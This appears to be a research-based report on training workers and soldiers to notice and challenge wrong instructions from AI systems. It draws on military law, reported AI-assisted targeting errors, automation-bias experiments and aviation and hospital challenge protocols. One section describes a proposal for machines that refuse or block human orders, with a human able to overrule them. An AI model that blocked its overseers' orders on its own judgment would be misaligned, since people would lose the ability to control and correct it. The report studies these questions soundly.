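The guide also tells service members not to delay compliance while they seek clarification, because American law requires immediate compliance unless an order indicates otherwise. As a result, they may get advice only after they have acted. Most workplaces can reverse this rule. If a system tells a clerk to delete a customer's records and the clerk has doubts, waiting an hour usually does little harm, while a deletion may be permanent. Employees should learn to delay the steps they cannot undo and carry on with the rest.

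The Orders Project's procedure gives little help with orders that are lawful but still troubling. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) proposes that an officer who thinks a lawful order threatens the constitution should object in writing to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general. The commander still decides whether to go ahead. Shulkitas reasons that one officer often sees only part of a pattern, and that a written record lets someone with a wider view put the parts together. The same reasoning applies to an AI manager that gives each of 40 employees slightly too little rest between shifts. Each employee might see only one unlucky week, but someone reading 40 short notes in one file would see a fault in the system.

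It is hard to say whether this teaching changes what soldiers do, because the evidence is mostly from surveys. UMass Amherst (2025) polled 818 active-duty service members and found that 80% understood their duty to uphold the law even against orders. Asked when they would disobey, just over 40% gave specific examples, according to Asia Times' *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025). The most common example, given by 26%, was harming civilians. About twice as many people recognised the general duty as gave an example of an order they would disobey, although some may have preferred not to write one out.

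Charli Carpenter, whose laboratory ran the poll, calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question" in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Maurer cites a survey of more than 700 paratroopers from the late 1970s, which found that those most committed to the army were the most willing to follow legal orders they thought immoral, but not orders that were definitely illegal. Neither survey compared trained soldiers with untrained ones or observed anyone refusing. So although people remember the military lesson, a trainer who copies it has no good evidence that they act on it.

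The teaching has at least one definite legal effect, which is to make it harder for a trained soldier to plead ignorance. Calley's panel could treat his training as evidence that he knew his orders were unlawful. A company could likewise use its own course to blame an employee who took it and then followed a bad instruction. That would be unfair if the employee had no time to check the instruction and nobody to call.

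### Whether to presume that an AI system's instruction is right

The presumption of lawfulness depends on facts about human superiors. An officer has training, a defined area of authority and usually access to a lawyer. Subordinates can ask the officer what an order means, and a court can punish the officer for giving a criminal one. Putting software in the chain of command guarantees none of this. The software may know more law than any officer, but someone has to test it to establish that, and a court cannot punish it.

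People may extend the presumption to software anyway. Maurer suggests, from his own experience, that soldiers are least likely to question an order when the task is routine and the order comes from a high-ranking superior they trust. An AI manager has no rank, but most of its instructions are routine, and a long run of sound ones encourages complacency.

One argument for presuming that the software is right is that a human commander chose to use it. On this view, its instructions are the commander's, just as a letter typed by a clerk is the commander's letter. American military law supports this only in part. In *United States v. Ranney* (2009), a case in the Orders Project's handbook, an airman automatically lost his driving privileges after an arrest for drunk driving, and drove anyway. The officer responsible for the ban had played no part in issuing it. The court held that the airman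 had not disobeyed a superior's personal command, which is the more serious offence, but that he could still be guilty of failing to obey an order.

The distinction is useful even though a driving ban is very different from an air strike. An organisation can require people to follow automated instructions, and someone in it remains responsible for them, but it's possible that nobody has checked a particular instruction. For example, a commander's approval of a targeting system in January does not include a check of the building it selects in June. Employees therefore have reason to accept an automated system's authority over routine work, but less reason to assume that a given instruction is sound.

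This could also matter for a soldier's own defence. Article 33 covers people acting on the order "of a Government or of a superior". Someone who follows a software recommendation without a human order to do so may struggle to show that they acted on such an order.

Another argument is that a good record can justify a presumption in software's favor. Walker-Munro points out that airline passengers trust autopilots because they are reliable, without understanding how they work. But he warns that past reliability is "no surety" of future performance, and argues that military personnel need ways to check information from an autonomous system before anyone gives the order.

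Even given Walker-Munro's caution, a good record is useful, but only for similar instructions from the same version of the system, and only if somebody has checked the results. Suppose a hospital audits 2,000 bed assignments made by its software and finds three bad ones. Porters can reasonably presume that the next bed assignment is right. The audit is no evidence about the software's first instruction to discharge a patient, and it may be little evidence about bed assignments after a major update.

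It would be unwise, then, to give AI systems the full military presumption, which only actual knowledge or obvious illegality can defeat. A specific reason to doubt an instruction from software should be enough to justify a quick check, even if it would not justify refusing.

### When a lawful-looking order has the wrong target

The manifest-illegality test works best on orders that are visibly criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners, which is shocking whoever gives it. The test would miss many errors by AI systems, because the mistake is in a fact that the order does not reveal. "Strike this building" is an ordinary order in wartime, and it reads the same whether the building is a barracks or a school.

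A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, may have gone wrong in this way. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military used Palantir's targeting system, Maven, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026), one strike killed about 120 children at the school. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

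AI's role in the strike has not been established. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The error could have come from an old database that would have misled human planners just as badly.

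Whatever the cause, a lesson on manifestly unlawful orders would probably not have helped a pilot who received the target as a set of coordinates. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, some people had doubts, and the failure was in what happened to those doubts afterwards.

The law of war's rule on verifying targets fits this kind of error better. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. This duty begins before anyone has a doubt, and it falls on the people with the most information. Countries differ in how strictly they apply it. Grimal and Pollard find that German commanders must verify every target, while American doctrine requires reasonable precautions.

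An employer could divide responsibility the same way. The manager who deploys a dosing system would be responsible for checking its data, and the nurse for refusing doses that are visibly wrong. Teaching the nurse to refuse would not make up for a manager who never checked the data.

### Checks before an AI-recommended strike

Grimal and Pollard, writing in the *Fordham International Law Journal* in 2021, would have machines do much of the checking. Their proposal reverses the usual problem, because in it a machine refuses a human's order. It would work in stages:

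1. The machine confirms that the order is authentic.
2. It tests whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions. These tests run continuously.
3. It compares the order with other treaties, human rights law and national military rules.

If an order fails, the machine can respond in three ways. In "passive refusal" it tells the person what is wrong and lets them give a similar order. In "active refusal" it rejects the order but still accepts similar ones. In "preventative refusal" it rejects the order and blocks similar ones in future.

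Grimal and Pollard argue that a machine would not act out of fear or revenge and could detect when a human was doing so. They compare it to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake. But they acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019. A machine that can block orders therefore needs a person who can overrule it, and that person must still decide when to trust the machine.

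The staged checks also depend on their data. If a military database lists a school as a barracks, the order will be authentic and the target will pass as military. The later stages will repeat the mistake unless one of them uses a different source, such as a recent photograph.

People can still use the sequence, with fewer steps. A pharmacist who receives an odd instruction from a hospital's AI system could check whether it really came from the system, then whether the dose is safe for this patient, and then whether hospital policy allows it. Separating the three kinds of refusal is also useful. If the mistake affects one patient, the pharmacist only has to refuse that dose. If the system has confused two drugs with similar names, someone should block the instruction for every patient until the supplier fixes the error.

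Grimal and Pollard would leave human dignity out of the machine's tests, because nobody has defined it precisely enough to program. That is a reason to keep people able to refuse. For example, a care worker may see that an efficient instruction to wash a resident in a corridor is degrading, even if it breaks no rule in the software.

A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, deals with the more usual case, in which a machine recommends and a human decides. It imagines a commander at 2:47 in the morning with a target recommended by an ally's AI system. The system reports a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and a legal officer has 30 of them to give advice. Because published Australian doctrine has no settled standard for such a decision, the commander has to make up a procedure on the spot. The article offers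 five draft procedures for units to adapt:

- **A call and response.** The operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about where the data came from. The commander acknowledges each one before authorising the strike.
- **A bias flag.** Staff mark a recommendation if its data has no known origin or comes from an ally, or if the model has recently changed. The strike can go ahead, but it needs more paperwork and may get a later review.
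- **A second pair of eyes.** Above a set level of risk, such as likely harm to civilians, a second person must also authorise the strike.
- **A legal script.** The legal officer works through five questions. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. Another is what the officer would ask with ten more seconds.
- **A review afterwards.** The unit records the model, its confidence and the checks that people made, and passes the records upwards to improve the doctrine.

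Nobody has shown that these drafts prevent mistakes, and some would probably help more than others. The call and response resembles the spoken challenges that airline crews use, and it makes people say a warning sign aloud. But it also makes them say "0.94" aloud, which may reassure them too much. The bias flag and the review help mainly with the next strike. The question about independent evidence is the most promising, because it could expose a wrong entry in the AI system's own data. A second person would add much less if they only looked at the same screen.

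Time is the main weakness. Five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each, which is enough to read out an answer but not to find one. The drafts would also need a default for when time runs out. Where nobody is in immediate danger, the safest default is not to strike unless someone has answered the question about independent evidence. A commander who has practised that rule would not have to find the courage to refuse at 2:47 in the morning.

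## Teaching people to recognise a wrong instruction

A procedure for refusing is useful only to someone who has noticed that an instruction may be wrong. Researchers have tried three main ways of teaching people to notice: warning them that the system makes mistakes, explaining how it works or how people misuse it, and letting them encounter some of its mistakes during practice. A good lesson helps people catch more wrong instructions while they object to correct ones about as often as before. In most of the experiments, people were free to reject the system's recommendations, so employees who risk trouble by objecting may benefit less from the same lesson.

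### Warnings

The simplest lesson is a one-sentence warning on a screen. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several versions using a medical task. Participants decided whether patients had a fictitious disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in images of their tissue. For the first 60 images, a simulated AI system labelled each one positive or negative. It mislabelled ten, which all had the same 40:60 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images on their own.

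In the first experiment, 175 university students read different introductions to the system. Students who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong followed 13% of the wrong ones, compared with 20% for students who read that 80% were correct and 29% for students who read nothing about accuracy. The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted images. By then the students given no figure were following more of the wrong recommendations, while the "20% wrong" group had stayed about as cautious as it began. The two accuracy statements give the same information, and the difference between the groups that read them could be due to chance, so the experiment is at best suggestive evidence for stating errors instead of accuracy.

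The warning did not lead students to reject good advice. In every group, they misclassified only 1–2% of the images that the system had labelled correctly.

The next two experiments used a vaguer warning, that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read it followed 17% of the wrong recommendations, while those who did not followed about 30%. When Vicente and Matute repeated the test with 243 people, the figures were 32% and 35%, which is not a reliable difference. A third group in the repeat read the warning but worked without the AI system. They misjudged only 4% of the images the system had mislabelled, an eighth of the rate among people who read the warning and used the system. The system prevented some errors on the images it labelled correctly, but over all 60 images its users still made about twice as many mistakes as people working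 alone.

The warning may have helped more after the researchers switched the system off. Unwarned participants kept making the system's characteristic mistake on 24% of the relevant images, compared with 15% for warned participants and 6% for people who had never used the system. Only the unwarned group did reliably worse than people who had never used it, although the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other. This matters for escalation because a supervisor who has approved a system's rotas for a year may have learned its mistakes, and may approve them again when an employee questions one.

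A rough idea of the error rate was not enough to protect people. In the first experiment, the students who had read no figure guessed that 22% of the recommendations were wrong, fairly close to the true 17%, but they still followed more of the wrong ones than the other students did. They needed to know where the errors were. A warning to look twice when the colours are nearly even would have covered all ten errors. Vicente and Matute did not test such a warning, but a hospital with good records could write its own, such as "check every dose for a patient under two".

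### Explanations

A longer lesson can explain how the system works, in the hope that people will then know when to doubt it. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested such a lesson in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave 19 Estonian school students a text about how ChatGPT produces its answers, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes. Another 17 students read only a brief general introduction. All 36 then tried eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of these answers were wrong.

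The students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% for the others, a statistically significant difference. In signal detection terms, the text lowered the students' criterion for rejecting an answer without any sign of improving their sensitivity. If the same rates applied to 1,000 instructions, 20 of them wrong, people who had read the text would catch one or two more of the wrong instructions and object to about 174 more of the correct ones.

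The students probably became more suspicious of ChatGPT's answers without being able to check them. After rejecting a wrong answer, they picked the right one from the four others only 32% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. In Vicente and Matute's task, by contrast, participants who had doubts could settle them by looking at the colours. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so the extra time did not help them tell the two apart.

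The sample was small and the text took about four minutes to read, so a proper course might do better, but even a long course leaves people vulnerable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group did significantly worse than the group with error-free suggestions. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much it helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

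An explanation may work better when it covers the user's mistakes instead of how the machine works. Skitka tested this in the study of students working alone or in pairs at a simulated cockpit, where an automated aid gave six wrong directives. Some students were told that they could check the aid's directives against the other instruments, and others were told that they must. A third group was also told that they must check, and learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. On average, students who were told they could check followed 3.84 of the wrong directives, those who were only told they must followed 3.31, and those who also learned about the errors followed 2.59, reliably fewer than either of the other groups.

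The explanation raised the catch rate from 36% to 57%. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen nor adding a second crew member made a detectable difference. The co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch instruments, so the result may not apply to a colleague whose only job is to check. No combination of training, prompt and partner reduced omission errors. Students still missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, although they had been taught to watch the instruments even when the aid was silent.

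Skitka's students had reliable gauges in front of them, so what the explanation covered is only one possible reason they did better than Puppart and Aru's students. Skitka also did not report how often each group rejected correct directives, so the lesson might have increased false objections.

### Explanation with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied a two-hour workshop in a French school. They compared 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 who attended it with 40 who did not. Those who attended learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, they then took a goal and a draft question for a chatbot, predicted whether the question would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the question if necessary. None of the exercises used the science problems from the test.

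Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question to put to the chatbot. Without the pupils knowing, half of these suggestions left out information that the chatbot needed. Accepting an incomplete question differs from obeying a wrong instruction, but avoiding either mistake requires noticing that something is missing before going ahead.

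Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% among the other pupils. The workshop pupils also accepted slightly fewer of the good questions, 74.4% against 79.2%, but this difference could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues calculated a sensitivity, *d′*, of 0.53 for the workshop pupils and 0.28 for the others. That difference was not statistically significant either, so the workshop may have made pupils somewhat more suspicious, somewhat more discerning, or both.

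The workshop had a clearer effect on what pupils did after accepting an incomplete question. Workshop pupils then asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, about twice as often as the others. They were also better at judging whether its answers were correct. When pupils without the training rejected a good suggestion, their marks were about four points out of 20 lower than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils' marks showed no such drop, apparently because they could write an adequate question of their own. A course can therefore be worthwhile even if it produces some groundless objections, provided it also teaches people to object in a way that does little harm.

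The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed in ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The final marks differed by only about one point out of 20, and nobody knows whether the habits lasted beyond two days. Medical schools are trying a similar format. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised with a chatbot.

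### Experience of failure

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology let people learn from experience that an automated aid could fail. Their experiments used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which keeps the oxygen, pressure and temperature steady until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. The aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and either recommends or carries out a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which shows its reading for ten seconds. They also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a symbol that appears at random. Before using the aid, they spent hours learning to find faults by hand, so they knew enough to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

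In an early experiment, some participants saw a diagnostic aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But they did not look at the instruments any more often while the aid was silent, and looking then is the only way to notice a fault the aid has missed.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tried the reverse with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of them, and the experimenter used feedback to make sure they knew. It worked perfectly for the other half. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes and met 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

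When the aid missed its first fault, 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms in training failed to notice in time, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. At the second miss, the figures were 18% and 22%. The second group had apparently learned about as much from one missed alarm during the task as the first group had learned in training.

The wrong diagnosis fooled 74% of the students, with almost no difference between the two groups. By that point everyone had met a missed alarm, so this comparison is a weak test of the training. The first nine faults provide a stronger test, because only one group had seen the aid fail by then. That group looked at the instruments more often between alarms, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. But when a diagnosis appeared, both groups checked only about 60% of the relevant readings. The students had learned to watch for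 missed alarms, but not to check diagnoses more carefully.

Bahner and colleagues concluded that the effect of training is specific to the kind of failure that people experience. People who experienced wrong diagnoses learned to check diagnoses, and those who experienced missed alarms learned to watch for them. Both results support the conclusion, but two small experiments cannot establish it firmly.

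### First and second failures

A larger experiment measured how well experiencing one failure protects people against another of the same kind. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students use the aid for either half an hour or two hours. At the end of the session the aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis, which was the first failure for half of them. The other half had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start.

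The wrong diagnosis was followed by 20.4% of students encountering the aid's failure for the first time, compared with 4.5% of those encountering it for the second. Everyone had been told beforehand that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it, so the difference is the effect of experiencing a failure in addition to being warned.

The effect on checking also outlasted the effect on trust. In the two-hour sessions, an early failure sharply reduced students' reported trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. Over the whole session, they looked at 97% of the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who saw no early failure. A trainer who asks people how much they trust the system could therefore wrongly conclude that the lesson has worn off.

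Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and Reichenbach and colleagues examined why. Six had not looked at all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

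*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports this experiment and an earlier one in which 18 people followed a wrong diagnosis. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. They spent no longer on the contradictory readings than on ordinary ones, while people who caught the error slowed down noticeably. Teaching someone to open the patient's chart before giving a dose is therefore not enough. In practice sessions, the trainer can cover the chart and ask what it said.

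Laboratory sessions compress months of work experience into hours. Reichenbach and colleagues expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make people more careless, but it had no detectable effect on how many followed the wrong one. This is weak evidence that seeing 5,000 correct instructions in a row wouldn't make an employee more likely to follow a wrong one. The experiments also cannot show whether one early failure would still affect people after a year.

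### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found that it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. The results below partly test their conclusion about training. Each pair of figures compares people who had the lesson with people who did not.

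| Lesson | Study | Wrong outputs followed | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that 20% are wrong | Vicente and Matute, first experiment | 13% v 29% | 1–2% in both groups |
| General warning | Vicente and Matute, second experiment | 17% v 30% | 1–2% in both groups |
| General warning | Vicente and Matute, third experiment | 32% v 35% | About 1% in both groups |
| Text about ChatGPT | Puppart and Aru | 49% v 56% | 37% v 19% |
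| Workshop with practice | Clerc and colleagues | 52% v 67% | 26% v 21% |
| Explanation of users' errors | Skitka | 43% v 64% | Not reported |
| Meeting a wrong diagnosis | Reichenbach and colleagues | 4.5% v 20.4% | Not reported |
| Meeting missed alarms | Bahner and colleagues | About 74% in both groups | Not reported |

The tasks differed too much to rank the lessons in the table, but none of the lessons eliminated the errors, so the verdict holds if "prevented" means "eliminated". Training is still worthwhile, because encountering one wrong diagnosis cut the share of people who followed the next by more than three-quarters. Manzey, who co-wrote the review, also took part in that experiment. In their 2012 paper, he and his colleagues suggest including practical experience of failures in training.

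The main gap in the case for this kind of training is that the Berlin reports do not give the rate at which people rejected correct diagnoses. Without that rate, nobody can tell from the reports whether experience of failure improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious. Students who had met an early failure checked more readings but took no reliably longer to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the extra checking seems to have added little time. A trainer who uses planted failures should still count how often trainees object to correct instructions.

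The review also explains why training has limits. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Skitka's students may have meant to follow the rule about checking every directive, but they also had to keep a marker on a moving target. Practice therefore needs to include the ordinary workload. A nurse who spots every wrong dose in a quiet classroom may still miss one when three patients are calling her. If she does, the hospital may have to change her workload or how she receives instructions, because another lesson on vigilance is unlikely to help.

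### Matching practice to the failures people will meet

If experience protects people mainly against the kind of failure they have met, a trainer has to know how the system fails before designing the course. The staff at Andon Market had plenty of experience with Luna's mistakes. After a month in which Luna ordered too many candles, an employee might well question the next stock order. The Berlin evidence suggests that this experience would not make the same employee any more likely to question a rota with seven consecutive working days. It would help even less if Luna failed to schedule anyone, because there would be no instruction to question.

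A hospital that uses software to instruct nurses might find three common failures in its records: doses that are too high, instructions meant for another patient, and allergies that the software fails to flag. To catch these, the nurse compares the dose with the usual range, the name with the patient's wristband, and the drug with the allergy list. Nurses who practised only with excessive doses would get no training in the other two checks. The missing allergy warning deserves particular attention because explanation did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's study, while direct experience of missed alarms did reduce them in Berlin.

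Trainees also need enough knowledge to tell that something is wrong. The Berlin participants could find faults by hand before they saw the aid. Puppart and Aru's students mostly could not solve the puzzles, and a warning about ChatGPT did not change that. An hour spent learning normal dose ranges may help a new nurse catch more wrong instructions than an hour spent learning how language models work.

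A few planted failures can be enough. One wrong diagnosis changed behaviour in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, and two missed alarms did so in the one by Bahner and colleagues. Most of the practice instructions should be right, so that trainees also learn when to carry on. Half of the answers in Puppart and Aru's test were wrong, which is fine for measuring judgement but would give trainees a misleading picture of a system that errs twice in a hundred instructions.

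### Errors made by language models

The Berlin aid had a short list of possible diagnoses, and operators could confirm most of them from two to four readings. A language model can misread a date, cite a regulation that doesn't exist, fail to apply a policy or give the right instruction to the wrong person. It can also give a plausible reason for each of these mistakes, a danger that NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". No course could include every error. If practice helped people catch only the exact mistakes they had practised on, it would be nearly useless for those who work under an AI manager.

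The evidence allows a broader reading. In Berlin, learning did not carry over between the aid's two functions, raising alarms and diagnosing faults, but meeting one wrong diagnosis did help people catch another. The workshop for French pupils gives some further reason for optimism. The pupils practised a general routine of judging a question, examining the answer and following up. They practised it on other subjects and still handled the science problems differently. But the evidence for transfer rests on a comparison between classes that the school did not assign at random, and the pupils' ability to tell good questions from incomplete ones did not reliably improve.

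It is also unclear whether people would separate the functions of a language model as the Berlin students separated alarms from diagnoses. The students' aid displayed the two separately, but Luna could put a calculation, a claim about the law and a request to lock the door into one message. An employee who catches an error in the calculation might then distrust the whole message, including the sensible request. Bahner and colleagues note that an earlier study by Muir and Moray found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. If that happened here, people would catch more of the errors they had not practised catching, but they would probably also raise more false objections.

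None of these experiments trained people on one kind of language-model error and tested them on another, so a trainer has to make a reasonable guess about what will work. Organising practice around checks seems most practical, because there are far fewer useful checks than possible errors. People can catch an invented regulation, a misquoted contract or a forgotten attendance policy by opening the original document. They can catch a wrong total by adding up the figures again, and an instruction that exceeds the system's authority by asking who approved it. Trainees could practise each check on several different errors, then face one they have not seen before, which would show whether the skill transfers.

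People checking an instruction have to use something other than the system's own explanation. If a system tells a pharmacist to double a dose because the patient's kidney function has improved, the explanation may be as wrong as the dose. The pharmacist could find the error by looking at the laboratory result.

The list of failures will also go out of date faster than it did for the Berlin aid. The experiments with ChatGPT mostly used GPT-4o and smaller related models, which are well behind current ones. Newer systems make fewer of the obvious mistakes that once prompted people to check, and the remaining mistakes may take more expertise to recognise. Andon Market now seems to run on a newer model, so a course built only on Luna's candles and lost rotas would already be out of date there.

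## Teaching people how to object

A person can notice that an instruction is wrong and still carry it out, or object so mildly that nobody recognises the objection. Airlines have trained crews to deal with this since the early 1980s, and hospitals later copied them. Both teach people what to say, in what order, and when to stop talking and act.

### A crew that ran out of fuel

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board when the crew found a problem with the landing gear. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while he dealt with it and had the cabin prepared for a rough landing. When he proposed circling for another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer replied that this would "really run us low on fuel here". The engineer did not say they had to land at once, and the captain kept circling. About fifteen minutes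 later, the engines began to fail. The aircraft crashed in a Portland suburb, and ten people died.

US accident investigators blamed the captain for not responding to the low fuel or to his crew's remarks about it. They also concluded that the other two crew members either hadn't understood how serious the shortage was or hadn't made that clear to him. They recommended teaching captains to involve their crews in decisions and the rest of the cockpit crew to be assertive.

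The result was crew resource management, training for crews in communication, monitoring and challenge. *Culture, Error, and CRM* traces the first courses to NASA's finding that pilot error played a part in most air crashes. The flight engineer on Flight 173 had the right fact and told the captain, but never asked him to act on it.

### Probe, alert, challenge, emergency action

Crew training often includes a graded challenge, a fixed sequence of increasingly direct objections that ends in taking action. One version has four steps but does not prescribe exact words, so the lines below only illustrate what the crew of Flight 173 might have said.

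| Step | Purpose | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Find out whether the captain has seen the problem | "How much fuel do you want left when we land?" |
| Alert | State the fact and what will follow from it | "In about twenty minutes the tanks will be empty." |
| Challenge | Reject the plan and propose another | "We can't wait fifteen minutes. We need to turn for the runway now." |
| Emergency action | Give a direct warning, then act | "Captain, you must land now." The co-pilot takes the controls. |

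The crew member moves to the next step if the response is inadequate, such as silence, a brush-off or a "yes" that changes nothing. If the danger is immediate, the crew member goes straight to the last step.

Some airlines prescribe the words for objecting. One airline's *Standard Operating Procedures* reserves the phrase "Captain you must listen" for emergencies, and a captain who hears it must abandon the current course of action. Another airline encourages first officers to say "Captain, I am uncomfortable", according to OPSGROUP's *How many pilots can stick their hand up*. This phrase is for a pilot who senses that something is wrong but can't yet say what.

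Pilots also need to know when they may take over. Bollweg's *Pilot Incapacitation and Crew Communication* describes a "two communication rule" for recognising that a colleague can no longer fly safely. If a pilot does not respond properly to two spoken messages, the other pilot takes control. One message is enough if the aircraft has already departed significantly from its procedures or flight path. Even with such a rule, pilots hesitate. Global Aerospace's *My Aircraft!*, an article from an aviation insurer, says that many consider it almost rude to take the controls from a qualified colleague.

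### The hospital versions

Hospitals borrowed the two-challenge rule from aviation. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends reserving it for situations with a high risk of harm. Under AHRQ's *Tool* on the rule, a staff member who has asked for clarification and is still worried must voice the concern at least twice to make sure the other person has heard it. If the outcome is still unacceptable, the staff member goes to a supervisor and then further up the chain of command.

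AHRQ illustrates the rule with a care-home resident who has just had a tooth out. A kitchen worker brings her a normal meal, and her aide says she needs soft food. The worker replies that the menu card lists a regular diet. The aide explains that the resident has just come from the dentist and that the nurse has ordered soft food, so the worker takes the tray back and asks his supervisor. The aide's second challenge added information missing from the menu card, which is more useful than repeating the first challenge more forcefully.

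A second hospital protocol, CUS, uses three phrases, which the Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) words as "I am Concerned, I am Uncomfortable, this might be a Safety issue." The speaker adds a reason to each. AHRQ's *Tool* on CUS describes a training video in which a nurse on a labour ward says she is concerned and reports the patient's vital signs. She then says she is uncomfortable with the baby's slowing heartbeat, and finally that the patient's safety is at risk. If nobody acknowledges the safety issue, the next step is to notify a supervisor.

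The American Hospital Association's *CUS* adds to the third phrase a demand to "stop the line", or halt the procedure. It also notes that the phrases work best if everyone in the organisation recognises them. A doctor who has never heard of CUS may take "I'm uncomfortable" as a remark about the speaker's feelings.

AHRQ lets any team member "stop the line", or halt a procedure, on discovering a serious safety breach. This power is narrower than a co-pilot's, because a nurse who halts a procedure cannot then choose a different treatment herself. A supervisor or another clinician with the authority to change the treatment has to do that. The APSF (2013), an American foundation for anaesthesia safety, describes a case in which a nurse questioned an oncologist's chemotherapy order. When he rebuffed her, she asked the department chair for advice, and the chair told the oncologist to use the correct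 protocol.

### Students who watched a doctor make a mistake

People who know that something is wrong may still not say so directly, even when a life seems to depend on it. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 59 Canadian students training as respiratory therapists or paramedics. Each student assisted an actor playing a senior doctor, who was struggling to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. The doctor kept trying while the patient's oxygen level fell, ignoring questions and offers of help. He also told most of the students, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." The researchers counted only direct challenges, such as telling him to stop or announcing that they would give the patient oxygen.

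All 59 students realised that the patient was in danger, and 38 (64%) challenged the doctor directly. The other 21 offered an average of four suggestions or questions and read the oxygen level aloud five times. Those who did challenge him averaged three suggestions or questions and three readings, partly because their simulations ended sooner. One student reported an oxygen level of 74% and added, "I think that's a little low." Counting how often people speak is therefore a poor way to measure whether they object.

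When the doctor claimed responsibility, some students backed away from the bed. Others used his claim in their reply, and one told him that everyone in the room was responsible for the patient. An employee could learn a similar answer to "the system takes responsibility for the schedule".

Violato and colleagues also tested a brief writing exercise. A week before the simulation, about half of the students wrote about how obedience can cause medical errors and what they would do to prevent one. The rest wrote about something neutral, such as a holiday. The exercise had no detectable effect. All the students, including the 21 who gave in, had also practised speaking up in a class about two weeks earlier.

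A distressed relative made more difference than the writing. The researchers put an actor playing the patient's sister in the room for half of the students, expecting her to distract them. Among the trainee respiratory therapists, 17 of 20 challenged the doctor when she was there, compared with 6 of 20 when she was not. Her distress may have made the danger harder to ignore. Someone working alone with an AI system has no such cue, so practice should include sessions in which only the evidence shows that something is wrong.

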